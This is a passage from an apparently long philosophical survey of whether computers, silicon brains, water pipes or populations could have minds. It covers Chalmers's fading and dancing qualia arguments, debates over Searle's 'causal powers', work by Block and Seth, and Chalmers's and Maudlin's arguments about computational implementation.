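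- Your conscious experience shrinks to nothing, but your behaviour doesn't change. When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to cry out that you are going blind. Instead you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."
- Your mental life continues as before, but you gradually lose the ability to act on it. In the end you are completely paralysed, and the doctors wrongly conclude that you have no mind left.

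Searle thought it very unlikely that silicon could do everything neurons do, but he regarded this as an empirical question. He used the cases to argue that the connection between mind and behaviour is only causal. Normally the brain produces mental states, which produce behaviour. In the second outcome, the chips maintain the behaviour after the mind is gone. In the third, the mind continues but no longer produces the behaviour. He concluded that having a mind does not consist in behaviour or functional role.

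The third outcome counts against behaviourism but not against the brain simulator reply. If you are paralysed, the chips aren't sending your muscles the signals your neurons would have sent, so they haven't reproduced your functional organization. Chalmers sets the case aside for this reason.

The second outcome is more relevant, and he thinks it makes no sense as Searle tells it. You are supposed to be amazed, to believe that you can't see, and to want to cry out. But your remaining neurons are firing just as they would if you could see, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Nothing in your head has changed that could be the amazement. Searle can't easily say that the amazement is independent of the brain, since he holds that the brain causes mental states, and he surely doesn't think that the chips are producing the new belief.

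Searle could drop the claim that you would be amazed and say instead that your experience might fade without your ever suspecting it. This version is coherent, and Chalmers's first argument is directed at it.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers thinks that direct appeals to intuition about the Chinese nation and the water pipes end in a stand-off, because a mass of neurons seems just as unlikely to have experiences. He tries to break it by assuming that absent qualia are possible under the actual laws of nature and showing what would follow. He agrees that we can at least make sense of a system that has our organization and no experience.

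The argument can be set out like this:

1. Suppose a silicon robot has the same fine-grained functional organization as you but no experience.
2. A series of systems connects you with the robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and they all share your organization.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades gradually.
4. It is very implausible that it stops suddenly.
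5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. It is implausible that there could be such a system.
7. Therefore the robot in step 1 probably has experiences after all.

"What it takes to share a brain's functional organization" explains what "fine-grained" means here. In the second step, the first chip needs devices that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When the neighboring neuron is also replaced, the two chips can be connected directly, and eventually these devices are needed only where the system connects to the body.

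If experience stopped suddenly during the replacement, replacing a single neuron out of about 10¹¹ would end it. Surgeons could switch your whole visual field on and off by swapping that neuron for its chip and back. They could then replace the neuron's own parts step by step, until swapping a few molecules had the same effect. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this.

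To illustrate the other possibility, he introduces Joe, who is about halfway along the series and is watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says his head is throbbing, but he sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge. He can still sort subtly different shades of red, though many of them look the same to him. His reasoning is sound and works just like yours, but he can never find out how wrong he is about his own experiences.

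Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person also responds more slowly and doesn't usually insist that she is wide awake. Joe's experience fades while his functioning stays exactly the same, and Chalmers thinks we have no reason to believe that this ever happens. He presents this as a judgment about plausibility and accepts that an opponent could hold that a case like Joe's is possible without contradiction.

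### Dancing qualia

Even if the robot has experiences, they might differ from yours. Where you see red, it might see blue. The first argument can't rule this out, because the systems in between could simply have intermediate colours, and none of them would have to be badly wrong about how vivid or varied its experiences were. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument:

1. Suppose you see an apple as red, and a silicon system with your organization sees it as blue.
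2. Consider the systems between you with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps lead from red to blue, and they can't all be too small to notice, so at least two neighbouring systems have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the silicon circuit that distinguishes one of these systems from the other, and install a copy in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the matching neural circuit.
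4. Flipping the switch changes the colour that this person sees.
5. The person's organization stays just as it would have been without the flip, so she doesn't notice anything, however closely she is watching the apple.
6. It is extremely implausible that such a large change could escape a rational person who was paying attention.
7. Therefore systems with the same fine-grained organization probably have the same experiences.

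If someone flips the switch back and forth, red and blue "dance" before her eyes while she calmly keeps describing a red apple. The argument also works against absent qualia, since her experience could alternate between vivid and faint. Chalmers finds such dancing harder to accept than Joe's condition, because the change is sudden and right in front of her.

Chalmers limits the circuit to a tenth of the brain because, if the switch replaced half of it, one could say that each flip created a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change. But replacing such small parts leaves room for very small differences in experience. Dark red might become a slightly darker red over ten steps, each too small to notice. Chalmers replies that differences this small wouldn't matter much. If colour experience depends mainly on a small part of the visual cortex, surgeons could also replace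 that whole part at once.

He also warns that if the material matters, our own qualia may be dancing now, because the molecules in our neurons change all the time. This is less convincing, because someone who thinks neurons matter can say that a neuron with new molecules still has the chemistry of a neuron, whereas a chip does not.

Chalmers imagines having the circuit installed in his own head. He knows he would report a constant red, and he thinks such evidence would be hard to dispute. But his organization guarantees that report whether his experience stays the same or flips a hundred times, so the report can't help us decide which happened.

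### What follows for the Chinese nation

Chalmers concludes that any system with the same fine-grained organization as a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experience. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance, and he applies it to silicon, water pipes and whole populations. Surgeons could replace your neurons one at a time with tiny homunculi, or with people of normal size who have radio links to your body. The result would closely resemble the telephone version of the Chinese nation. Each homunculus could then take over a second neuron's work, keeping written records, and the merging could continue until one homunculus did everything. He thinks that this system, much like Searle's room, would also have your experiences, provided that the written records preserved the causal organization. The homunculus himself would not have them, since he only carries out the causal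 steps.

A person with a radio can't respond within a few thousandths of a second, so nobody could connect part of the nation to a brain running at normal speed. Chalmers suggests experimenting on slowed-down versions instead. The change of speed might by itself change someone's experience, though he sees no reason to expect it.

Chalmers's arguments apply less clearly to the nation as Block described it. Each of Block's citizens handles one square of a machine table and doesn't stand in for a particular neuron, so replacing neurons one by one never produces his system. One could instead replace a larger and larger region of the brain with people who follow a single table for the whole region. The replacement would send the right signals to the remaining neurons, but nothing inside it would correspond to the neurons it replaced. Chalmers could then no longer say, as he did against Searle,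 that the brain's workings had not changed in any way that could affect what the patient believed.

Even where the arguments apply, they don't refute all of Block's position. Block argued against the claim that pain and a functional state are *the same state*. Chalmers argues only that the laws of nature connect organization with experience, and he allows that experience may be something beyond the physical. Someone could agree with him that the telephone nation would have a headache and still agree with Block that having a headache isn't just having a certain organization.

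### Could anyone be so wrong about their own experience?

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can't be badly mistaken about what she is experiencing. Some patients with brain damage seem to be counterexamples, since they insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers answers that something has gone wrong with the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's thinking is as good as anyone's. He admits that a change at the edge of the visual field might escape notice, but he thinks it would be odd if the material mattered only for things we weren't attending to.

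A more serious objection is that the evidence for the assumption is too narrow. Everyone we know to be reliable about their own experience has a brain made entirely of neurons. If neurons produce both the experience and the judgments about it, the two will normally agree. Someone who thinks that chips could take over the judgments but not the experience will expect Joe's judgments not to match his experience, and the evidence from ordinary brains can't show that she is wrong. Chalmers can say that a theory without people like Joe is simpler. That is an advantage, but how much it counts depends on how likely one already thought it was that the material matters.

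Searle could also deny that Joe is mistaken. If beliefs depend on the brain's causal powers as much as experiences do, Joe's beliefs fade along with his experiences. He says that the uniforms are bright red, but he no longer fully believes it, and some of his words may be closer to the noises that Pylyshyn described. Chalmers objected that the amazed patient had no room for new beliefs, but this reply requires only the loss of old ones. It is strange to say that someone who talks perfectly sensibly has lost half his beliefs, but less strange than Searle's existing view that a full simulation, which talks just as sensibly, has no beliefs at all.

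Another objection is that a series of small changes proves little about where the series ends. If someone replaces a glass of wine with water drop by drop, no single drop turns the wine into water, but the glass ends up full of water. This is a good objection to anyone who argues that the room must understand because no single turn of Hofstadter and Dennett's knobs would destroy understanding. Chalmers's argument is different, because he allows that experience could fade gradually and then gives a separate reason, with no parallel in the wine case, for doubting that anyone like Joe could exist.

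His arguments are also about experience, while the brain simulator reply is about understanding. Suppose the Chinese speaker, halfway through her operations, says she follows the story perfectly. It wouldn't be so surprising if she were wrong, since people often think they have understood a lecture when they haven't. But a few questions usually expose that mistake, and she would answer every question as well as she ever did.

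## What Searle means by causal powers

Searle thinks a silicon brain might understand Chinese and a simulated brain would not, because a thing understands only if it has causal powers equal to those of the brain. By these he means whatever in the brain produces intentionality and, in his later writings, consciousness, but he doesn't say which features those are. In 1980 he wrote only that he understands English because he is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which under certain conditions can produce perception, action, understanding and learning.

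### Three claims about brains and minds

Searle makes three claims with this notion, and they need different kinds of support:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's.
3. Running a program doesn't by itself give anything such powers.

Searle treats it as an empirical fact that brains cause minds. He says mental states are literally a product of the brain's operation, whereas a program isn't a product of the computer that runs it. He also thinks that what happens inside the brain is enough to produce mental states. Whitmer's defence of Searle, *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, explains this with the example of someone who hallucinates a tree. Her mental state can be the same as that of someone who really sees one, so even an isolated brain in a vat could have experiences of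 trees. Searle disagrees here with Fodor, who thought that beliefs about hamburgers need the right causal connections with the world.

Searle calls the claim about equal powers a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause minds. The claim about programs is not trivial, and he supports it with the Chinese Room. He concludes that creating a mind would require duplicating the brain's causal powers, and that designing a program would not be enough.

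Searle allows that something other than neurons could produce intentionality. He compares asking whether Martians could have it to asking whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. Whitmer quotes him as saying that a system with mental states "might use a different chemistry", provided that it could cause what the brain causes. Later in the 1980 paper, Searle uses photosynthesis to make a different point, that intentionality is as likely as photosynthesis or lactation to depend on the biochemistry that gives rise to it. His two uses of photosynthesis are compatible, because in both he treats intentionality as a biological process and leaves it to scientists to discover what else could produce it.

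Searle therefore mostly accepted what he called the many mansions reply. Its supporters, at Berkeley, said that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes he thought essential, and that this would be artificial intelligence. He objected only that they had changed the definition of strong AI from the precise thesis that mental processes are computations to anything that artificially produces and explains cognition.

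### Equal in what respect?

Searle called the claim about equal powers trivial. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, MacQueen (1990) disputed this in *Not a trivial consequence*, and Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain*. The subtitle of Searle's reply, "The necessity of sufficiency", fits a very modest version of the claim, on which anything that produces a mind must have powers sufficient to produce one.

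It is hard to argue with that version, but there are others. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, considers three things that "equal" might mean:

- **Equal in being able to cause minds.** The claim is then trivially true. But nobody can assume that computers lack this ability, because that is what the dispute is about.
- **Equal in every respect.** Computers obviously don't have all the powers of a brain, but the claim no longer follows from the fact that brains cause minds. Atomic bombs cause death, and so does dynamite, which is far less powerful.
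- **Equal in the respects that matter for causing minds.** This is what Searle seems to have in mind when he compares brains with engines. If his petrol engine drives his car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that did the same would need at least as much power.

The engine comparison works because engineers can measure an engine's power on a test bench before putting it in a car. Hauser argues that there is no similar test for "brainpower", since the only way to find out whether something has enough of it to think is to find out whether it thinks. He considers the suggestion that higher abilities depend on lower ones, so that a pocket calculator can't really calculate because it can't perceive anything, but one could just as well conclude that calculating doesn't require perception.

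Hauser believes that many readers shift from one meaning to another. They accept the claim because it is trivial, notice that computers are unlike brains, and conclude that computers can't think. Searle doesn't need to argue this way, because his case against strong AI rests on the claim that programs add no causal powers. He could drop the word "equal" without weakening that case.

But the ambiguity does affect Searle's answer to the brain simulator reply, which is that a simulation leaves out the brain's causal properties. If those properties are just whatever produces understanding, he is saying that the simulation doesn't understand because it lacks what it takes to understand. Supporters of the reply deny this, so he has to rely on the water pipes to show that they are wrong. If he means particular features of neurons, he has a separate reason for rejecting the simulation, but he needs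 to explain which features they are and why they matter.

### A name for something unknown

Richard Rorty and Jerry Fodor both complained in 1980 that Searle had named something unknown without explaining it. Rorty's comment was titled "Searle and the special powers of the brain". The complaint recalls a joke in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power".

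A name for an unknown cause can still be useful. Ships' surgeons knew that something in lemons prevented scurvy long before chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930. The phrase "whatever in lemons prevents scurvy" didn't describe the substance's chemistry, but it referred to something real, and researchers could look for it by giving different foods to guinea pigs with scurvy and seeing which animals recovered. Searle could say that neuroscientists are now in the position of those researchers. But they lack a test as good as the one on guinea pigs, since the patient in Pylyshyn's example would report that she understood whether or not she did.

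The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that it is no more obvious how neurons could produce intentionality than how silicon could. Searle can accept this, because he claims to know only that brains produce minds, not how. But the objection weakens his remark that water pipes and toilet paper are the wrong kind of stuff. We can't tell by looking at neurons that they can produce a mind, so we shouldn't expect to be able to rule out pipes by looking at them.

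The comparison with photosynthesis has the same weakness. Chemists know that photosynthesis uses light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and that chlorophyll contributes by absorbing light and passing on electrons, so they can test whether another pigment would do that job. Nobody can yet give a similar description of what neurons contribute to understanding.

Whitmer tries to explain on Searle's behalf what these causal powers are. The parts of a human brain affect one another through electrochemical signals, so he concludes that another brain will have the same intentional states only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way. He thinks silicon chips could meet this condition if each one reproduced the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaced. He thinks a program that merely described the chips would not meet it, because the program has only an equation where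 a chip takes in three electrical impulses and gives out two.

Whitmer's premises are that having the brain's powers is *sufficient* for intentional states, and that the brain's parts happen to exercise those powers electrically. His conclusion that electrical interaction is necessary doesn't follow. An atomic bomb is sufficient to kill someone, but it isn't necessary. Electrical interaction also doesn't distinguish the two cases he wants to separate, since a computer that works out the equation passes currents between its parts too. The more important difference is between separate chips and a shared processor, and a functionalist can also consider that important without thinking that the material matters.

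### Powers of control

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, agrees with Searle that the brain's causal powers are important, but he means different powers, those needed to guide a body through life. These include seeing, talking, deciding and acting in time to do any good.

Dennett imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. In one sense they have the same abilities, because they compute the same function. But if the fast machine needs one second to notice a car and step out of its way, the slow one needs more than 11 days. Dennett says we could, for this reason alone, call the fast machine a mind and not the slow one. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. If everything around the slow machine slowed down by the same factor, it would do just as well.

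On this view, the water pipes lack a mind because they are too slow, not because they are made of the wrong substance. The man who works them is about 10¹⁴ times slower than the speaker's brain on the earlier estimate, which makes him slower than even the beer cans.

Dennett allows that the substance might still matter indirectly, by limiting how fast the program can run. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. The largest supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ arithmetical operations a second, so his estimate is no longer a reason to think electronics is too slow. But Dennett also suggested, crediting the biologist Jacques Monod, that each neuron might use the molecules inside it to compute when to fire. A chip that modelled those molecules would be larger than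 they are and might not keep up, in which case only organic tissue could run the right program fast enough.

Dennett didn't put much weight on this. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, had told him that any time a neuron gained from its fast molecules would be lost as their effects slowly spread and built up into a pulse. But the example shows how someone could believe that only brains can have minds and still support strong AI, as Dennett understood it.

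Searle replied that control powers "by themselves are irrelevant". He distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce the right outputs for given inputs, and says that a robot with only the second power "might be a total zombie", acting like a person without having a mind. Speeding up the pipes would therefore make no difference. He can also point out, as with the pipes, that a speed requirement goes beyond the program. Dennett answers that strong AI is committed only to programs that run fast enough to control a body. That position is reasonable, but it is not the one Searle set out to refute.

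Dennett objects mainly that no one could detect the powers Searle cares about in anyone else. If surgeons opened your head and found silicon chips, you would know that chips can produce a mind, but no one else would. If they found chips in another person's head, her perfect performance would give you no reason to believe that she had a mind. Dennett wonders how Searle can be sure about ordinary brains. Perhaps left-handed people have brains that only mimic the ones that produce minds, and asking them would not settle the question.

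Searle has a good answer about left-handers. Their brains have the same kinds of cells and chemistry as other people's, and similar causes generally have similar effects. This answer doesn't extend to silicon, because we would have to know which similarities matter. Neuroscientists could look for them by comparing a brain that is awake with the same brain under an anaesthetic. If some process always stops when people lose consciousness, that is evidence that consciousness depends on it. But an anaesthetic that alters the chemistry of synapses also alters the pattern of firing, so it would be hard to tell from the comparison which change was responsible. Experiments on brains may therefore be unable to settle Searle's question, even if it is empirical, as he says.

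Dennett and Searle each accuse the other of dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the body. Dennett says Searle gives biochemistry the same wondrous power that Descartes gave to immaterial souls. Searle says strong AI treats the mind as having no intrinsic connection with the brain, since the same program could run on an electronic machine or even a "Hegelian world spirit". Neither accusation is very convincing, because Searle thinks the powers he can't identify are ordinary physical ones, and Dennett thinks a program does nothing until a physical system runs it at a suitable speed.

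### Block on roles and realizers

Several philosophers and scientists have recently looked for the biological conditions that Searle left unspecified, though they are mainly interested in consciousness. Block's "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, depends on a distinction between a role and its realizer. Fragility is a role, since to be fragile is to break when struck. Its realizer is the physical structure that makes a particular thing break, which may differ between a wine glass and a biscuit. Neuron N's role is to fire when its weighted inputs reach 4, and a living cell, a chip or a water tank with a float could realize that role.

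Computational functionalists hold that the right computational roles are sufficient for consciousness. Block argues that this conclusion is premature, because the biological mechanisms that realize those roles might matter too. The argument develops his 1980 comparison of felt qualities with the fluid in a hydraulic computer.

The mechanism he is looking for would be "subcomputational", meaning it would help carry out the brain's computations without being one of them. The release of neurotransmitter at N's synapses would be a natural candidate. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a critical discussion of the paper, credits him for looking for a mechanism but repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question, "Where's the mechanism?" It also asks what problem the breakthrough Block hopes for would solve, and how we would know we had found it.

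Block admits that subcomputational processes might turn out to be computational too. A neurotransmitter, for example, has a role in passing signals from one cell to the next. If a different molecule could do the same, we can ask the original question again on a smaller scale, namely whether consciousness depends on the role or on the molecule.

A biological requirement for consciousness could also exclude some animals. If consciousness needs a particular mechanism, an animal without that mechanism would not be conscious either. Ned Block's website lists his forthcoming reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, titled "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)".

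### Seth on life

Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle, who called his own view "biological naturalism", required only the right causal powers and left open what sort of thing might have them. Seth's version is stricter because it requires life, although he says that life need not be carbon-based. He doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but says it may have to be closer to a living thing than a conventional digital computer is.

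Part of his case is that digital computers leave out features of the brain that might matter. They carry out what he calls Turing computation, in which a machine applies fixed rules to symbols one step after another. Only the order of the steps matters. The program for N gives the same result whether a thousandth of a second or a century passes between adding A's weight and adding C's. In a brain, the exact timing might matter. So might electromagnetic fields that vary continuously, or neurotransmitters that diffuse freely instead of crossing a single synapse. A digital computer can approximate many such processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. If consciousness depends on one of these processes itself, running a program is not enough to produce it.

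Dennett and Seth both give time a role. Dennett holds that a system has to respond fast enough to the world around it. Seth's suggestion is about the timing of events inside the brain, which could matter even for someone lying still in the dark.

Seth's positive proposal connects consciousness with how living things keep themselves alive. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. A related theory, active inference, adds that an animal acts to make its predictions come true, for instance by moving into the shade when its body is warmer than expected. Both theories are associated with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how a system stays within the range of states in which it can survive. Seth also uses autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces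 its own parts. Neither a computer nor Searle's system of water pipes has to rebuild its parts to keep running a program.

These suggestions are much more definite than Searle's, but critics doubt that they support Seth's conclusion. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the general approach but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, life would not be the condition that matters. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of predictive processing and the free energy principle to rule out artificial consciousness.

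The response *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* makes a more basic objection to the views Seth presents in a video. It argues that Seth shows the brain has non-computational features that could be essential for consciousness, but that he gives no strong evidence that they are. This seems right. Brains are also warm, and nobody takes that as a reason to think that consciousness requires warmth. We still need an explanation of why metabolism, for example, should produce experience when the control of an equally complicated chemical plant presumably doesn't.

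In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel raises two difficulties that also apply to Searle. First, most people accept that aliens with unfamiliar bodies could be conscious, and anyone who accepts this but excludes computers has to explain why some differences in material are acceptable and others are not. Searle accepts that Martians could be conscious, and his only general answer is that they must have the right causal powers. Second, if two systems could be alike in every important psychological respect while only one was conscious, consciousness would play no important psychological role of its own, which is hard to believe. Searle's robot zombie raises the same problem, at least if it can reason and plan as well as a person.

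Block looks for what Searle left out in the mechanisms beneath the brain's computations, and Seth looks for it in the processes that keep an organism alive. But even if one of them is right, that wouldn't show that a simulated brain fails to understand Chinese. Seth mentions that some aspects of the mind could be computational while consciousness is not. If understanding a story is one of those aspects, the simulation could understand that the man left without eating his hamburger and feel nothing. Searle would reject this because he came to believe that understanding requires consciousness, but he would need an argument for that connection as well as a theory of what neurons do.

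## What it takes to share a brain's functional organization

Functionalists hold that anything with a brain's functional organization has the same kind of mind, so they don't need a theory of what neurons are made of. But people arguing about pipes, crowds and programs have mostly assumed that these things can have that organization. Whether they can have it depends on how much two systems must have in common to count as having the same organization.

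### Three standards of sameness

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) compares several machines that copy a system with only two parts, X and Y. Each part is on or off, and so is the input. Both parts update at the same time at every step. X takes Y's previous value, and Y turns on if exactly one of X and the input was on, and off otherwise. The output is the value of X.

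| State now | Next state if the input is off | Next state if the input is on |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Both off | Y only |
| Y only | X only | Both on |
| X only | Y only | Both off |
| Both on | Both on | X only |

The weakest standard is that two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. A list that stored the right output for every possible series of inputs would meet this standard, though nothing in the list would correspond to X or Y. The list would be enormous, since there are 1,024 possible series of ten inputs and about 10³⁰ possible series of a hundred.

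A stronger standard is that the two systems share a machine table. A dial with four positions, one for each row, could meet it if gears always turned it to the right position for the input. The dial would have a position for "X only" but no part that is X.

The most demanding standard is that the two systems have the same pattern of causal dependence among their parts. X and Y must be separate parts, and each must respond to the other as in the original, even in situations that never come up. We can test this by forcing Y on and checking that X comes on at the next step, whatever X was doing before. The dial fails this test because each position sets both X and Y, so nobody can force Y on without also settling whether X is on.

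Chalmers relies on this third standard when he imagines replacing a brain part by part. He calls organization "fine-grained" when it is described in enough detail to determine how the system behaves, and he usually takes the parts of a brain to be neurons.

If we ignore speed and assume that nobody makes mistakes, the cases compare with the speaker's brain like this:

| System | Same inputs and outputs | Same machine table | Same dependence among parts |
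|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's water pipes, with floats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle's water pipes, if the man ignores the water | Yes | Yes | Not among the tanks |
| The man imagining the firings | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Block's Chinese nation | Yes | Yes | No |
| The telephone version of the nation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A serial computer running the simulation | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Block's own nation fails the third standard because none of its parts corresponds to a particular neuron. The man who imagines the firings presumably stores his memories of A and C in overlapping groups of his own neurons. If he instead wrote each value on its own slip of paper, the slips could serve as the separate parts.

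A serial computer keeps the values for A and C in separate places in its memory, and the value it stores for N depends on both. But the values affect one another only through the processor, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether that is enough for the computer to share the brain's functional organization.

### A wall that runs a word processor

In 1980 Searle assumed that the pipes had the formal structure of the speaker's brain. Ten years later he decided that he shouldn't have treated formal structure as something a machine simply has. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he claimed that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor. His reason was that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain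 runs.

Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. Manufacturers can make a carburettor from brass or steel, but not from pigeons, because it has to produce certain physical effects. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and Pylyshyn had suggested that trained pigeons could do the job. Since we can describe anything in 0s and 1s, Searle concluded that syntax, unlike a physical feature such as mass, exists only relative to someone who interprets the system.

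Searle presents this as a separate argument from the Chinese Room, which was meant to show that running a program isn't enough for meaning. His new claim is that there is no plain fact about which program something is running. If he is right, strong AI is too unclear even to be false. But the wall example also raises a problem for his water pipes, which were supposed to have the speaker's formal structure without any understanding. If the pipes have that structure only because someone describes them that way, it is unclear what the example could show. Searle can answer that he was granting his opponents their assumption for the sake of argument.

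Putnam had published a more detailed version in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticizes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam takes a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can tell its states in the seven minutes apart. If we call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and its states in the other minutes B, the rock goes through the series ABABABA, as the machine does.

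### What the wall would have to do

Chalmers answers that such a labelling matches only one run of the machine. To implement a computation, a system must also be one that would reliably go on to the right next state if it were in any of the other states.

The two-part system shows what the wall lacks. Suppose the system starts with only Y on and receives the inputs off, on, on. According to the table, it goes from "Y only" to "X only", then to "both off", then back to "Y only". Meanwhile, the wall passes through four physical states. If we label the first and last "Y only", the second "X only" and the third "both off", the wall's sequence matches the system's.

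But the run has used only three of the eight entries in the table. If the first input had been on, both parts should have come on next, but our labels don't make the wall do that. It would probably have carried on as before. The wall also needs one region that is X and another that is Y. If someone had switched off only the Y region at the start, the X region should have stayed off at the next step. We have no reason to think any two regions of a wall are related in this way.

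Even this tiny system is fairly demanding. Each of the eight entries specifies one of four next states, so 4⁸ = 65,536 tables are possible, and the wall has to fit the right one. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, makes the same calculation for a system of 1,000 parts with ten possible values each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must lead to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of states would do this is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times. A brain has far more than 1,000 neurons.

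The requirement of separate parts is important because Chalmers found that a version of Putnam's trick succeeds without it. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If the first machine also has a complete record of its inputs and a dial for any states that the record doesn't cover, we can match its records with the second machine's internal states so that every conditional in the second machine's table comes out true. A machine that only records its inputs would therefore count as testing for primes.

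So sharing a machine table is hardly more demanding than giving the same outputs. This is a serious problem for machine functionalism, because it leaves the theory little better off than behaviourism. It also gives functionalists a principled reason to say that Block's original nation was not organized enough like a person.

The trick becomes practically impossible with separate parts. Every part would need a record of the past states of all the parts, so in a two-part system the records would at least double in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 10³⁰ times as long. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests requiring that a uniform mechanism produce each kind of transition, but leaves the details open.

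Searle had expected this kind of answer. He thought a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall but wouldn't help, because a physical state counts as computational only when someone assigns it a role. Chalmers agreed that one object can implement several computations. The computer on his desk was running a text editor and a clock, and it was running both regardless of which one an observer chose to mention.

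If water reaching a line in one tank opens a valve to another, it does so whatever anyone takes the tanks to represent. Searle can refuse to call this syntax, but a functionalist needs only the valve's dependence on the water level. Kanai and Ma add a condition meant to remove any role for the observer. The states we group together must be ones whose differences affect how the system behaves when someone disturbs it, rather than groupings that exist only in a clever code.

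Chalmers also applies his account to the Chinese Room. The man's brain has one causal organization, and the marks he makes on paper have another, because each mark depends on earlier marks in the way the program requires. Chalmers compares the room to a computer running two programs and says we should expect two minds. Like the systems reply, this argument assumes that the right organization is enough for a mind, but it does identify something, other than the man, that has that organization.

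### Maudlin's Olympia

On Chalmers's account, what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in situations that never arise. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, accepts for the sake of argument that walls don't implement every program. He defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same trace as a program, meaning the series of states in one particular run. If only what actually happens can affect experience, the trace should be all that matters. Maudlin had already described a machine that raises this worry.

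The machine in Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) uses water, but his argument doesn't depend on the intuition that water can't feel. He calls appeals to that intuition the "ploy of funny instantiation" and gives them no weight, since he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons produce toothaches. He also thinks the man in Searle's thought experiment proves little, because if running a program produced a toothache, we wouldn't expect a man who ran it by hand to feel it.

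Maudlin argues instead that three claims can't all be true:

1. For any experience, there is a program such that anything running it on a certain input has that experience.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
3. What a system experiences during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so adding an object that doesn't interact with it makes no difference.

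He thinks a computational theory of consciousness needs the first two. He calls the third the supervenience thesis, and most people who think experience depends on brain activity would find it hard to deny.

The argument starts with an ordinary computer called Klara that uses troughs of water as memory. Klara runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache, and it responds correctly to any input. Maudlin then describes a second machine, Olympia, designed around a record of what Klara does on one input. Olympia's troughs stand in the order in which Klara used them, and a mechanical arm moves along the row, leaving each one full or empty as the record requires. An Olympia for the two-part system would go from "Y only" to "X only" to "both off" and back to "Y only", like the labelled wall, even if the inputs had been different.

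Olympia's activity seems too simple to count as the computation, so by the second claim it has no toothache. Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara at each step. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains that a Klara takes over whenever the input differs from the original. Olympia and the attached Klaras now respond correctly to every input, so they are running the program. By the first claim, they have a toothache when they receive the original input.

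But none of the Klaras does anything on that input. The arm moves along the troughs exactly as it did before anyone attached the Klaras. By the third claim, they can't have made the difference between a toothache and no toothache.

Maudlin keeps the supervenience thesis and concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. A defender of such a theory could instead say that Olympia had a toothache all along. But then an arm filling and emptying troughs in a fixed order would be enough for pain, and it would be hard to say what the program contributed.

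The main reply rejects the third claim. It holds that a system's organization includes what its parts *would* do, so the Klaras belong to it even when they are idle. In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Hardcastle makes the related objection that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the actual computations. Many ordinary facts depend on things that stay idle. In an example from John Locke, a man chats happily in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. He isn't free to leave, although he never tries the handle and the lock doesn't affect the conversation.

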